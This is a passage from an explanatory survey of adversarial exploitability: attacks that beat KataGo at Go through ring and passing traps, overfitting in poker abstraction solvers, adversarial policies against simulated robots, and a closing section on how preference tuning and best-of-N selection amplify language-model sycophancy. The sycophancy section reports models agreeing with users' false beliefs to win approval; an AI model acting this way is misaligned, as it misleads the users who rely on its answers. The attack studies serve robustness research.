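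A little search nearly stops this attack. At eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of games. At 16 visits, that version won only 8%. A simple patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has useful moves stopped the attack completely. But the patch added a weakness, because in some positions passing is the right choice, and the patched program must instead play a stone that loses it a group.

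### Winning by capturing a ring

The researchers then repeated the whole procedure against the patched program. The new adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of KataGo's total, and found a much more serious weakness. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
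| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

An expert player on the team analysed one win move by move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small group that any experienced player would call dead, meaning its owner cannot save it. Everywhere else it played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones closed around the dead group and joined up to form a ring.

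From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside over more than 100 moves, so KataGo had many chances to respond. Just before move 189, it could still have saved the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere, the adversary's next stone made the capture unavoidable, and the group was large enough that losing it decided the game.

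In a typical game of this kind, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% almost throughout, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses heavily if the trap fails. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes ten sample games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

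### A weak player, and a strategy people can learn

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go very badly and loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked as a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, won two games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

This loop rules out the possibility that the researchers had simply trained a stronger Go program. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move in its search also did not help it and may have hurt, which supports the same conclusion. The loop also casts doubt on the hope that greater skill makes programs more robust. Earlier researchers had argued that in real games like Go, such loops become rarer as players improve, so the strongest programs would rarely lose to weak opponents.

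The strategy is simple enough for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

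The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had beaten top professionals. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves in these games, so its predictions were often wrong. These win rates are therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable the other programs are. KataGo's creator, David Wu, tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, and found that all of them misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. He thought an adversary trained against one of those programs would probably beat it consistently.

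### Why self-play missed it

Wu traces the error to the way KataGo counts liberties. Each layer of its network can pass information only between neighbouring points, so the network has to count a large group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. That works if the group branches like a tree, because a total never returns to where it started. In a ring, a total can come back around and be added again. The network might count a ring with five liberties as having ten after a second lap and fifteen after a third, so a group about to be captured would look very safe.

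Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens. As evidence, he found that KataGo judges a position correctly if he edits it to break the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues also broke the ring, by changing a single stone. This barely affected the state of the game but drastically changed KataGo's evaluation. The differences in the network's activity were concentrated in a few channels of one late layer.

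A correct method for counting liberties in rings exists, but it would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity. Learning it would have helped KataGo very little in self-play. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the Go news. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, fixing the mistake would raise its win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. It probably lost fewer in self-play, because its opponent was a copy of itself that also misjudged the ring and often would not have attacked it.

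The ring attack fits the first mechanism from the theory, in which training corrects only the errors that occur during training. An adversary that can produce a ring in nearly every game makes a one-in-a-thousand problem routine. If this mechanism is responsible, training on rings should reduce the error, and KataGo's judgement of many ring positions did improve quickly after Wu added some to its self-play.

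### Beating KataGo by playing well

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier in a very different way, although PC Gamer's report, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, calls Shin the first human to defeat it.

Shin started each game with two extra stones. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He still resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

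In the second game Shin chose a long, intricate opening called the Flying Dagger. It was once a known weakness of Go programs, but KataGo had since been trained on a large collection of its variations. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin played it to fill up the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He then defended his lead through a difficult middle game and won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided complicated fights, held on to territory and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

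KataGo still played strongly in the games it lost to Shin. Two stones are worth about 17 points, so it made up roughly 12 points in the second game and 6 in the third, and lost only because it had started too far behind. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by playing well. Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win by exploiting the ring. KataGo's training rewards strength in ordinary play, but you can predict almost nothing from that strength about how it does against someone who knows this weakness.

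### Did more training make KataGo easier to beat?

The Go attacks are strong evidence for the weak claim because the ring weakness persisted through tens of millions of games of self-play. At about the same time, a second research group built an adversary that beat a replica of AlphaZero, the program whose methods KataGo builds on, in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

For the strong claim, the relevant evidence is how different versions of KataGo compare. Wang and colleagues tested the ring adversary at many stages of its training against three patched checkpoints, all playing without search:

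| KataGo checkpoint | Share of the final network's training data | Attack fitted to the early checkpoint | Attack fitted to the final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2% | Works well | Works poorly |
| Middle | 42% | Works poorly | Works well |
| Final | 100% | Works poorly | Works well |

(The middle checkpoint is a quarter of the way through the series of saved networks, but it had already seen 42% of the data.)

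Neither attack alone can settle the matter, because the early and late networks have different weaknesses.

The games suggest that the late attack fails against the early checkpoint because that checkpoint plays more defensively. Partway through its training, the adversary used a forerunner of the ring attack, which captured large groups that were running out of liberties. As this attack improved against the later networks, it began to fail against the early one. The early checkpoint made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The team's expert found no sign that it understood the danger any better. KataGo may therefore have lost a defensive habit that sometimes protected it by accident, though it probably did not lose an ability to recognize the trap. The possible loss of that habit is the closest the Go results come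 to supporting the strong claim.

The early checkpoint misjudged liberties in many kinds of position, so the adversary quickly learned to beat it without any consistent strategy that the expert could identify.

The passing attack shows even more clearly why reusing one attack can mislead. The adversary that beat the final network in 99.9% of games won only about 22% against the middle checkpoint. Judging by that attack alone, the extra training seemed to make KataGo far more vulnerable. But the researchers also tested some very crude opponents, and without search or the patch, the middle checkpoint lost every game to one that played random legal moves. The final network did much better against the crude opponents. Its worst result was losing 45% of its games as black against a program that placed random stones around the edge. More training had removed some very easy ways to beat KataGo,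 though a trained adversary could still find another.

None of this settles whether the final network is more exploitable overall. The ring adversary trained against the checkpoints one after another, rather than starting afresh against each with the same amount of training, so it had already learned from beating the earlier networks when it faced the final one. The networks also differ in size. The early one has 6 blocks of layers, the middle one 20 and the final one 40, so any difference between them could come from size as well as from training.

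Search is a cleaner test, because the network stays the same and only the number of visits changes. More optimization pressure of this kind made KataGo harder to beat, with the adversary's win rate falling from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million. Part of that fall may come from a mismatch, since the adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 visits and its own search modelled KataGo as playing without search. To get around this, the team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at about 1,600 visits, and reran the search with more. The extra search improved KataGo's evaluation of the trap itself, since its top choice was a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

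An adversary trained against more search can partly compensate for that search by setting deeper traps. In wins by an earlier version, which had trained against at most 256 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In the final version's wins against ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

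More search reduces the weakness in Go without removing it, and the checkpoint results are slight evidence against the strong claim. All these win rates are only lower bounds on exploitability, because Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, far too many for anyone to compute the best possible attack. Researchers can compute the best attack exactly in some much smaller games.

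## Do poker and robot agents become more exploitable as training goes on?

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, researchers can calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would win from a program. They can repeat the calculation throughout the program's training, so poker gives the most direct test of the strong claim.

### Computing the best attack

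The two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public cards, and bet over four rounds. A program's strategy gives the probability that it will fold, call or raise in each possible situation. An adversary who knows the strategy can use the program's bets to work out how likely it is to hold each possible hand.

Suppose that in the last round the program bets 2 chips into a pot of 4, and that under its strategy 40% of such bets are bluffs. If an adversary's hand beats only a bluff, calling wins 6 chips against a bluff and loses 2 otherwise. The average gain is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 chips, so the adversary should always call. Choosing the action with the highest average gain in every situation, working from the end of the game back to the start, gives the *best response*, the strategy that wins the most against this program.

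The game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, and a computer examining three billion a second would take about ten years to visit them all. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Much of the saving comes from processing as a group all the states that look the same to an onlooker who sees only the bets and the public cards.

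The researchers measured exploitability in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the larger forced bet that opens the hand. A program that always folds is exploitable for 750 milliblinds, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The exploitability of seven programs from a 2010 competition ranged from 135 to 422. The top-ranked program was exploitable for 300, more than twice as much as a rival that lost to it by about 3 milliblinds a hand. As in Go, a program's results against ordinary opponents were a poor guide to how much it could lose in the worst case.

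### Where exploitability stops falling

The full game was too large for these developers to solve directly, so most of them solved a simplified, or *abstracted*, game. They grouped hands of similar strength, and the program had to play every hand in a group the same way. To play the real game, the program looked up which group its hand belonged to.

A common solving method, *counterfactual regret minimization*, works much like self-play. Two strategies play each other, and after each round the algorithm shifts both toward the actions that would have done better. The average of the strategies across all rounds approaches perfect play in the abstracted game. But the abstraction usually restricts both players, so the program is trained against an opponent who also treats all the hands in a group alike, while a real opponent can tell those hands apart.

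Johanson and colleagues stopped the solver at various points and computed how exploitable its strategy was in the full game. Exploitability fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, even as the strategy kept improving in the abstracted game. They called this a form of overfitting. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, followed the curves for two abstractions of almost the same size:

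| Abstraction | Lowest exploitability reached | Exploitability after further solving | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of hands | 277 | 305 | 10% |
| 9,000 groups of hands | 241 | 289 | 20% |

The second abstraction can use more groups because the program doesn't keep track of which groups its hand was in during earlier rounds. On a 48-core computer, the low point came after 45 minutes with the first abstraction and within an hour with the second.

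This is a nearly ideal test of the strong claim because the algorithm and the abstraction stay the same and only the amount of solving changes. The best response is refitted to each victim, and no other attack can do better, so a mismatch between attack and victim cannot explain the result.

The strong claim holds here only after the turning point. Before that, more optimization made the program harder to exploit. The later increase in exploitability was moderate, since both final strategies were still far less exploitable than folding every hand.

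### Why more solving can hurt

A small example from Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, shows how this can happen. The player chooses A or B, and the opponent chooses c or d. (The original has two more options for the opponent, which do not affect the result.) The player's scores are:

| | Opponent plays c | Opponent plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 8 | 0 |
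| Player plays B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the abstracted game leaves out d. A player who trains in it meets only c, against which A scores 8 and B only 5. If the player starts by always choosing B, training gradually replaces B with A:

| How often the player chooses A | Score in the abstracted game | Worst score in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 1 time in 9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |
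| Half the time | 6.5 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Always | 8 | 0 | 5.33 |

The training score rises throughout. Exploitability falls to zero and then climbs far above its starting value, because the player has learned to take advantage of an opponent that cannot play d. The poker curves have the same shape but rise much less.

Waugh and colleagues used the example to make a different point, that giving a player more options can make its strategy worse. They found the same effect in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings). When neither player could tell a jack from a queen in their own hand, the solved strategy could be exploited for 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both could tell all three ranks apart, the figure rose to 360. Even the least exploitable solution to the second game came to 358, so the rise was not due to the solver picking an unusually bad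 solution.

In 2011, Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands in full-sized Texas hold'em, and with each of them, larger and more detailed abstractions produced less exploitable strategies. The University of Alberta's competition programs also became steadily less exploitable over four years as their abstractions grew. So using extra computing power to solve a more detailed game usually made a program less exploitable, but using it to keep solving the same simplified game could make the program more exploitable.

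If the perfect solution to the abstracted game isn't the least exploitable strategy, one solved with a slightly wrong objective might be less exploitable. When Johanson and colleagues added a 4% bonus to the winner's payoff during solving, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 261 milliblinds in the real game, compared with 267 for the strategy solved with the true payoffs. They suggested that the bonus might mask some of the errors the abstraction causes, but they had no firm explanation.

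### Solving against an opponent who sees everything

The rise in exploitability disappears if the program trains against an opponent who plays the full game. Waugh and colleagues proved that a finer abstraction for the player then never makes the solved strategy more exploitable. By the minimax argument, that strategy is also the least exploitable one the player's abstraction allows.

Storing a complete strategy for such an opponent would take about 140 terabytes of memory. In 2012, Johanson and colleagues found a way to avoid storing the whole strategy, which reduced the memory needed to about one gigabyte. At each step, their algorithm draws some public cards at random, computes the opponent's best response only for the part of the game that follows those cards, and then discards that response. The program's own abstraction stays as coarse as before.

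| Abstraction | Ordinary solving, at its lowest | Ordinary solving, at the end | Solving against a full-game opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of hands | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups of hands | 241 | 289 | 61 |

Stopping the ordinary solver when it was least exploitable would have reduced exploitability by 28 milliblinds with the first abstraction and 48 with the second. Changing the opponent reduced it by more than 200 with each. Most of the exploitability therefore came from the specification, and running the solver too long added a smaller amount.

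A smaller poker game that ends after two betting rounds is a useful control because the solver can handle it without abstraction. Without abstraction, the ordinary algorithm became steadily less exploitable as it ran. Its exploitability settled at 103 milliblinds when Johanson and colleagues abstracted both players, but reached 25 when they abstracted only the program and left the opponent unrestricted. More optimization is harmful here only when the specification leaves out some of what a real opponent can do.

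The safer strategies did worse in matches between programs. In the full-sized game, they lost to ordinary strategies that used the same abstraction, by about 25 milliblinds a hand with 10 groups and 18 with 9,000. They also did worse than the ordinary strategies against a program with an abstraction 100 times larger. A developer who judged the two methods by these matches would have picked the more exploitable one.

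Researchers eventually overcame the limits of abstraction in poker. Johanson (2016) reports the first solution of any competitively played game with hidden information.

### When nobody can compute the best response

Two-player poker without fixed bet sizes has around $10^{160}$ decision points, so researchers have to approximate the best response, as they do in Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) does this by training an adversary that combines a neural network with search. The attack on the AlphaZero replica comes from the same paper. More search helped the victim there, as it did with KataGo, but that comparison varied the amount of search, not the amount of training.

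Robots pose the same problem, because their positions and movements vary continuously. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play to compete one-on-one. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. The other games are a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling, which is played by either two humanoids or two four-legged robots.

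The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and needed about eight hours on four processor cores. It could observe the victim's actions but could not see inside the victim's network. In the blocking game, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

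To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary. It did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%:

| Runner | Loses to ordinary blocker | Loses to adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

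So the adversary wins through what the runner sees. It exploits the same information that helps the runner in ordinary games, and that information is much like the fragile features in the image-classifier model. But blinding the runner is a weak defence. The adversary had trained against the sighted runner, and the ordinary blocker already beats the blind one 78% of the time, so the best attack on the blind runner must do at least that well.

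The runner fell because the adversary had found particular movements that made it fail, not just because those movements were unfamiliar. An opponent that moved at random pushed the runner's network into an almost equally unusual state but won less than 1% of games. When the researchers trained the runner further against the original adversary, that attack mostly stopped working, but an attack refitted to the retrained runner won at least as often by tripping it.

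Gleave and colleagues also proposed that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. In sumo, the adversary's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers a humanoid victim observes but only 15 for a four-legged victim, and the adversary won much less often against the four-legged robots. This fits the proposal, but it is weak evidence because a four-legged robot is harder to knock over regardless of what it observes.

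An adversary may not need to compete with its victim. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained adversarial agents that share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task. These agents cut the success of trained victims by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. The attacks worked better when the victim's task was harder.

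These robot studies support only the weak claim, because Gleave et al. and Peng et al. both attacked finished policies. The masking result suggests testing earlier checkpoints too. If a runner learns to rely on its opponent's position only late in training, earlier checkpoints should be less vulnerable to an adversary that wins by lying down, even if they run less well.

### A badly tuned attack makes an agent look safe

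That test requires tuning the attack separately for each checkpoint. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show how much the tuning matters. They studied adversaries that learn to distort a robot's sensor readings slightly, which is a more direct kind of interference than lying in its path. They trained one type of adversary with 432 combinations of settings against each of six agents designed to resist such attacks.

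Andam and colleagues listed the strongest 5% of the 432 settings (about 22) for each agent, and the lists had little in common. A tester who reused the best settings against one agent on another could easily miss the second agent's weaknesses and call it robust. Earlier studies had typically tried between 30 and about 200 attackers per agent, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328, drawn from three types of attack.

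How robust an agent appears depends on the type of attacker used to test it. One of their agents, trained on a walking task called Walker2d, scored 5,781 undisturbed. The strongest of 600 attackers of one type reduced its score only to 4,701, but the strongest of 432 attackers of another type reduced it to 1,624. The training reward made a similar difference for Peng and colleagues' bystanders. On one StarCraft map, they cut the victims' win rate by 80% when trained with the new reward, but by only 15% with a conventional one.

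Averaging over many attackers can also hide a weakness. In one comparison, the agent with the best average score across all 432 attackers failed almost completely against a few of them, while another agent never did. An adversary can choose the attack that works, so the second agent is safer. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few per cent.

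Their worst-case results also show how poorly ordinary scores predict robustness. The table compares the agent with the highest undisturbed score on each task with the agent that did best under its worst attack:

| Task | Agent | Undisturbed score | Score under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Highest-scoring | 5,666 | −89 |
| HalfCheetah | Most robust | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | Highest-scoring | 3,555 | 1,129 |
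| Hopper | Most robust | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | Highest-scoring | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker2d | Most robust | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the agent with the highest undisturbed score had the lowest score of the six under attack. On Hopper, the top undisturbed scorer was the second most robust. The HalfCheetah and Walker2d results may not support the strong claim, because all the agents trained for the same two million steps and differed in training method. The pattern could come from the methods, some of which give up ordinary reward to gain robustness.

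Attacking successive checkpoints of one robot would separate the two, but a search this thorough takes a lot of computing. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours per task to attack the six agents, or roughly 1,400 per agent. At that rate, testing ten checkpoints of one robot on one task would take about 14,000 processor-hours.

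## How can training on human approval make a model easier to sway?

A language model will sometimes give a false answer just because the user says they believe it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, added hesitant suggestions to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Newer models differ widely in how often they adopt a user's suggestion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models suggestions that conflicted with their first answers, half of them right and half wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21% of the time.

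Sycophancy lets people manipulate a model because they can choose its answer by stating the belief they want it to agree with. A model that made the same mistake whatever users said would be wrong, but users couldn't steer it. A customer who tells a shop's sycophantic assistant that the warranty covers water damage may get it to agree, and the next customer may get it to agree with a different claim.

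Models already defer to claims in a prompt before any preference tuning, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Tuning can then strengthen or weaken this tendency. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive the condition that determines which happens.

### How pressure changes the rate of agreement

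Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Ideal tuning at pressure $\beta$ weights each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward.

Say the base model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting. At $\beta = 1$, the weight on agreement grows from 0.30 to 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, while the weight on correction stays at 0.70. The tuned model therefore agrees 0.82/1.52 = 54% of the time. The table also shows what happens if correcting earns the extra unit instead:

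| Pressure $\beta$ | Agrees, if agreement earns more | Agrees, if correction earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% |

For this prompt, the same optimization pressure makes the model much easier to sway if agreement is rewarded more than correction, and much harder to sway if correction is rewarded more. The strong claim is therefore true only in the first case.

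Real answers earn many different rewards, so the theorem covers the general case. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\beta}(A=1) - \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average on the right are over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. The denominator is always positive, so the covariance alone decides whether agreement rises or falls. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 0.36/1.52 = 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

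If $p$ is the base model's rate of agreement, the covariance equals

$$p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the correcting ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the base model almost never agrees, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model is largely protected. But this protection gives way under heavy pressure. If the base model agrees 1% of the time and agreement earns one more unit, the tuned model agrees 3% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 17% at $\beta = 3$ and 60% at $\beta = 5$.

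Under light pressure, the change is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. A developer can therefore predict the direction of the change under light tuning just by comparing these two averages.

### Rare answers can reverse the effect

As optimization pressure grows, the averages can indicate the wrong direction, because the weight $e^{\beta r}$ grows so quickly with reward that a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others.

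In an example from Shapira and colleagues, answers that agree with the user always earn a reward of 1, while answers that correct the user usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. In the table, 1% of the correcting answers earn 3. The last column swaps the rewards, so correcting answers always earn 1 and 1% of the agreeing answers, perhaps unusually persuasive ones, earn 3.

| Pressure $\beta$ | Agrees, with rare high-scoring corrections | Agrees, with rare high-scoring agreement |
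|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 9% | 64% |

The last column is more worrying. A developer who tested the model at $\beta = 1$ would see that tuning had nearly halved agreement with the false belief, but tuning the same model harder against the same reward would make it more than twice as easy to sway as the base model.

The reversal happens because tuning also changes which agreeing answers the model gives. At any point, a little more pressure raises agreement if the model's current agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than its correcting ones. Only 1% of the base model's agreeing answers are the high-scoring kind, but at $\beta = 2$ about 80% are. By then, agreeing answers have an average reward of 2.4, compared with 1 for corrections.

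In practice, too, a reward model can give a high score to an answer that persuasively agrees with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers agreeing with each, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then scored these answers and a set of corrections with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The agreeing answer scored higher than a plain correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower almost half the time.

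### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but depends on how answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Let $U$ be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, so the rate of agreement changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$.

If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the chosen answer agrees unless all N samples are corrections. If the model agrees 30% of the time at baseline, agreement rises to 76% with four samples and 99.7% with sixteen. A tiny difference in score has the same effect here as a huge one, whereas in training a smaller gap needs a larger $\beta$ to have the same effect. Rare answers can reverse the direction here too. With the rewards from the last column of the table above, agreement falls to 2% with four samples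 but rises to 95% with a thousand.

In experiments with real reward models, picking the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) has increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked a model for feedback on 300 poems and told it that the user liked or disliked each one. When they picked the answers with UltraRM, a public reward model, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as N increased toward 32. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model, best-of-N made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake.

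Claude 2 nevertheless repeated users' mistakes more often as it was trained against that reward model. The theorem allows for this because the covariance depends on the starting model and the prompts as well as the reward. A developer therefore can't tell whether a reward model is safe without checking which model and prompts it will be used with.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

The usual method of fitting a reward model to people's comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that they choose answer $y$ over $y'$ with probability

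$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, the reward model must score the agreeing answer $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher to match their preference. Tuning can turn this mild preference into a near certainty. If the model agreed 30% of the time before tuning, it agrees 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 59% at $\beta = 3$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$, where $\beta$ is how heavily tuning weights the reward.

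Shapira and colleagues prove that if some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, the mean reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If no set of scores can, the gap still has the same sign as the raters' bias, as long as that bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

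How often agreement wins doesn't determine its average reward, because the log-odds also reflect how badly it loses. Suppose a tenth of agreeing answers are so absurd that raters choose them over corrections only 1% of the time, while they choose the rest 60% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than correction's. Very light tuning would therefore reduce agreement, but by $\beta = 1$ the model has almost stopped giving the absurd answers, and agreement has risen from 30% to 37%.

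Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that collecting ratings this way produces more sycophantic models, but do not test this.

The evidence on raters suggests a real but uneven bias. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although they also favoured truthful answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable:

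| Dataset | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The preference for agreement with false moral claims is strongest in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. That fits the conjecture about who does the rating, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

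Using AI raters does not necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of an AI rater that followed a constitution. The constitution explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still favoured it.

### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which a user either hesitantly suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. They scored all 128 with three public reward models (0.4 to 7 billion parameters) trained on human comparisons.

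Agreeing with the user had a higher average reward than correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, then, correction had the higher average reward, and the theory predicts that light tuning would make the model harder to sway.

The true share could be lower. The instructions for agreeing answers called for support, so the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging style rather than to agreement itself. The paper also lists a prompt template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and rewarding agreement there would not be a fault.

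The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, using the same reward model to choose. As predicted, agreement rose with N where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, so a gap measured on one model's answers can predict the direction of change in another's. Predicting the effect of best-of-N is easier than predicting the effect of training, because best-of-N follows the reward model's ranking exactly.

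Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of training directly, using reinforcement learning on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Another language model scored its answers. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, they did one run with a scoring guide that favoured the value and another with a guide that favoured its opposite. The guide that favoured social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

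After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500. This matches the theory, since the reward set the direction and further training increased the effect. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

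### Penalizing agreement with false beliefs

If the reward favours agreement, developers can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps tuning from raising agreement above the base model's rate:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

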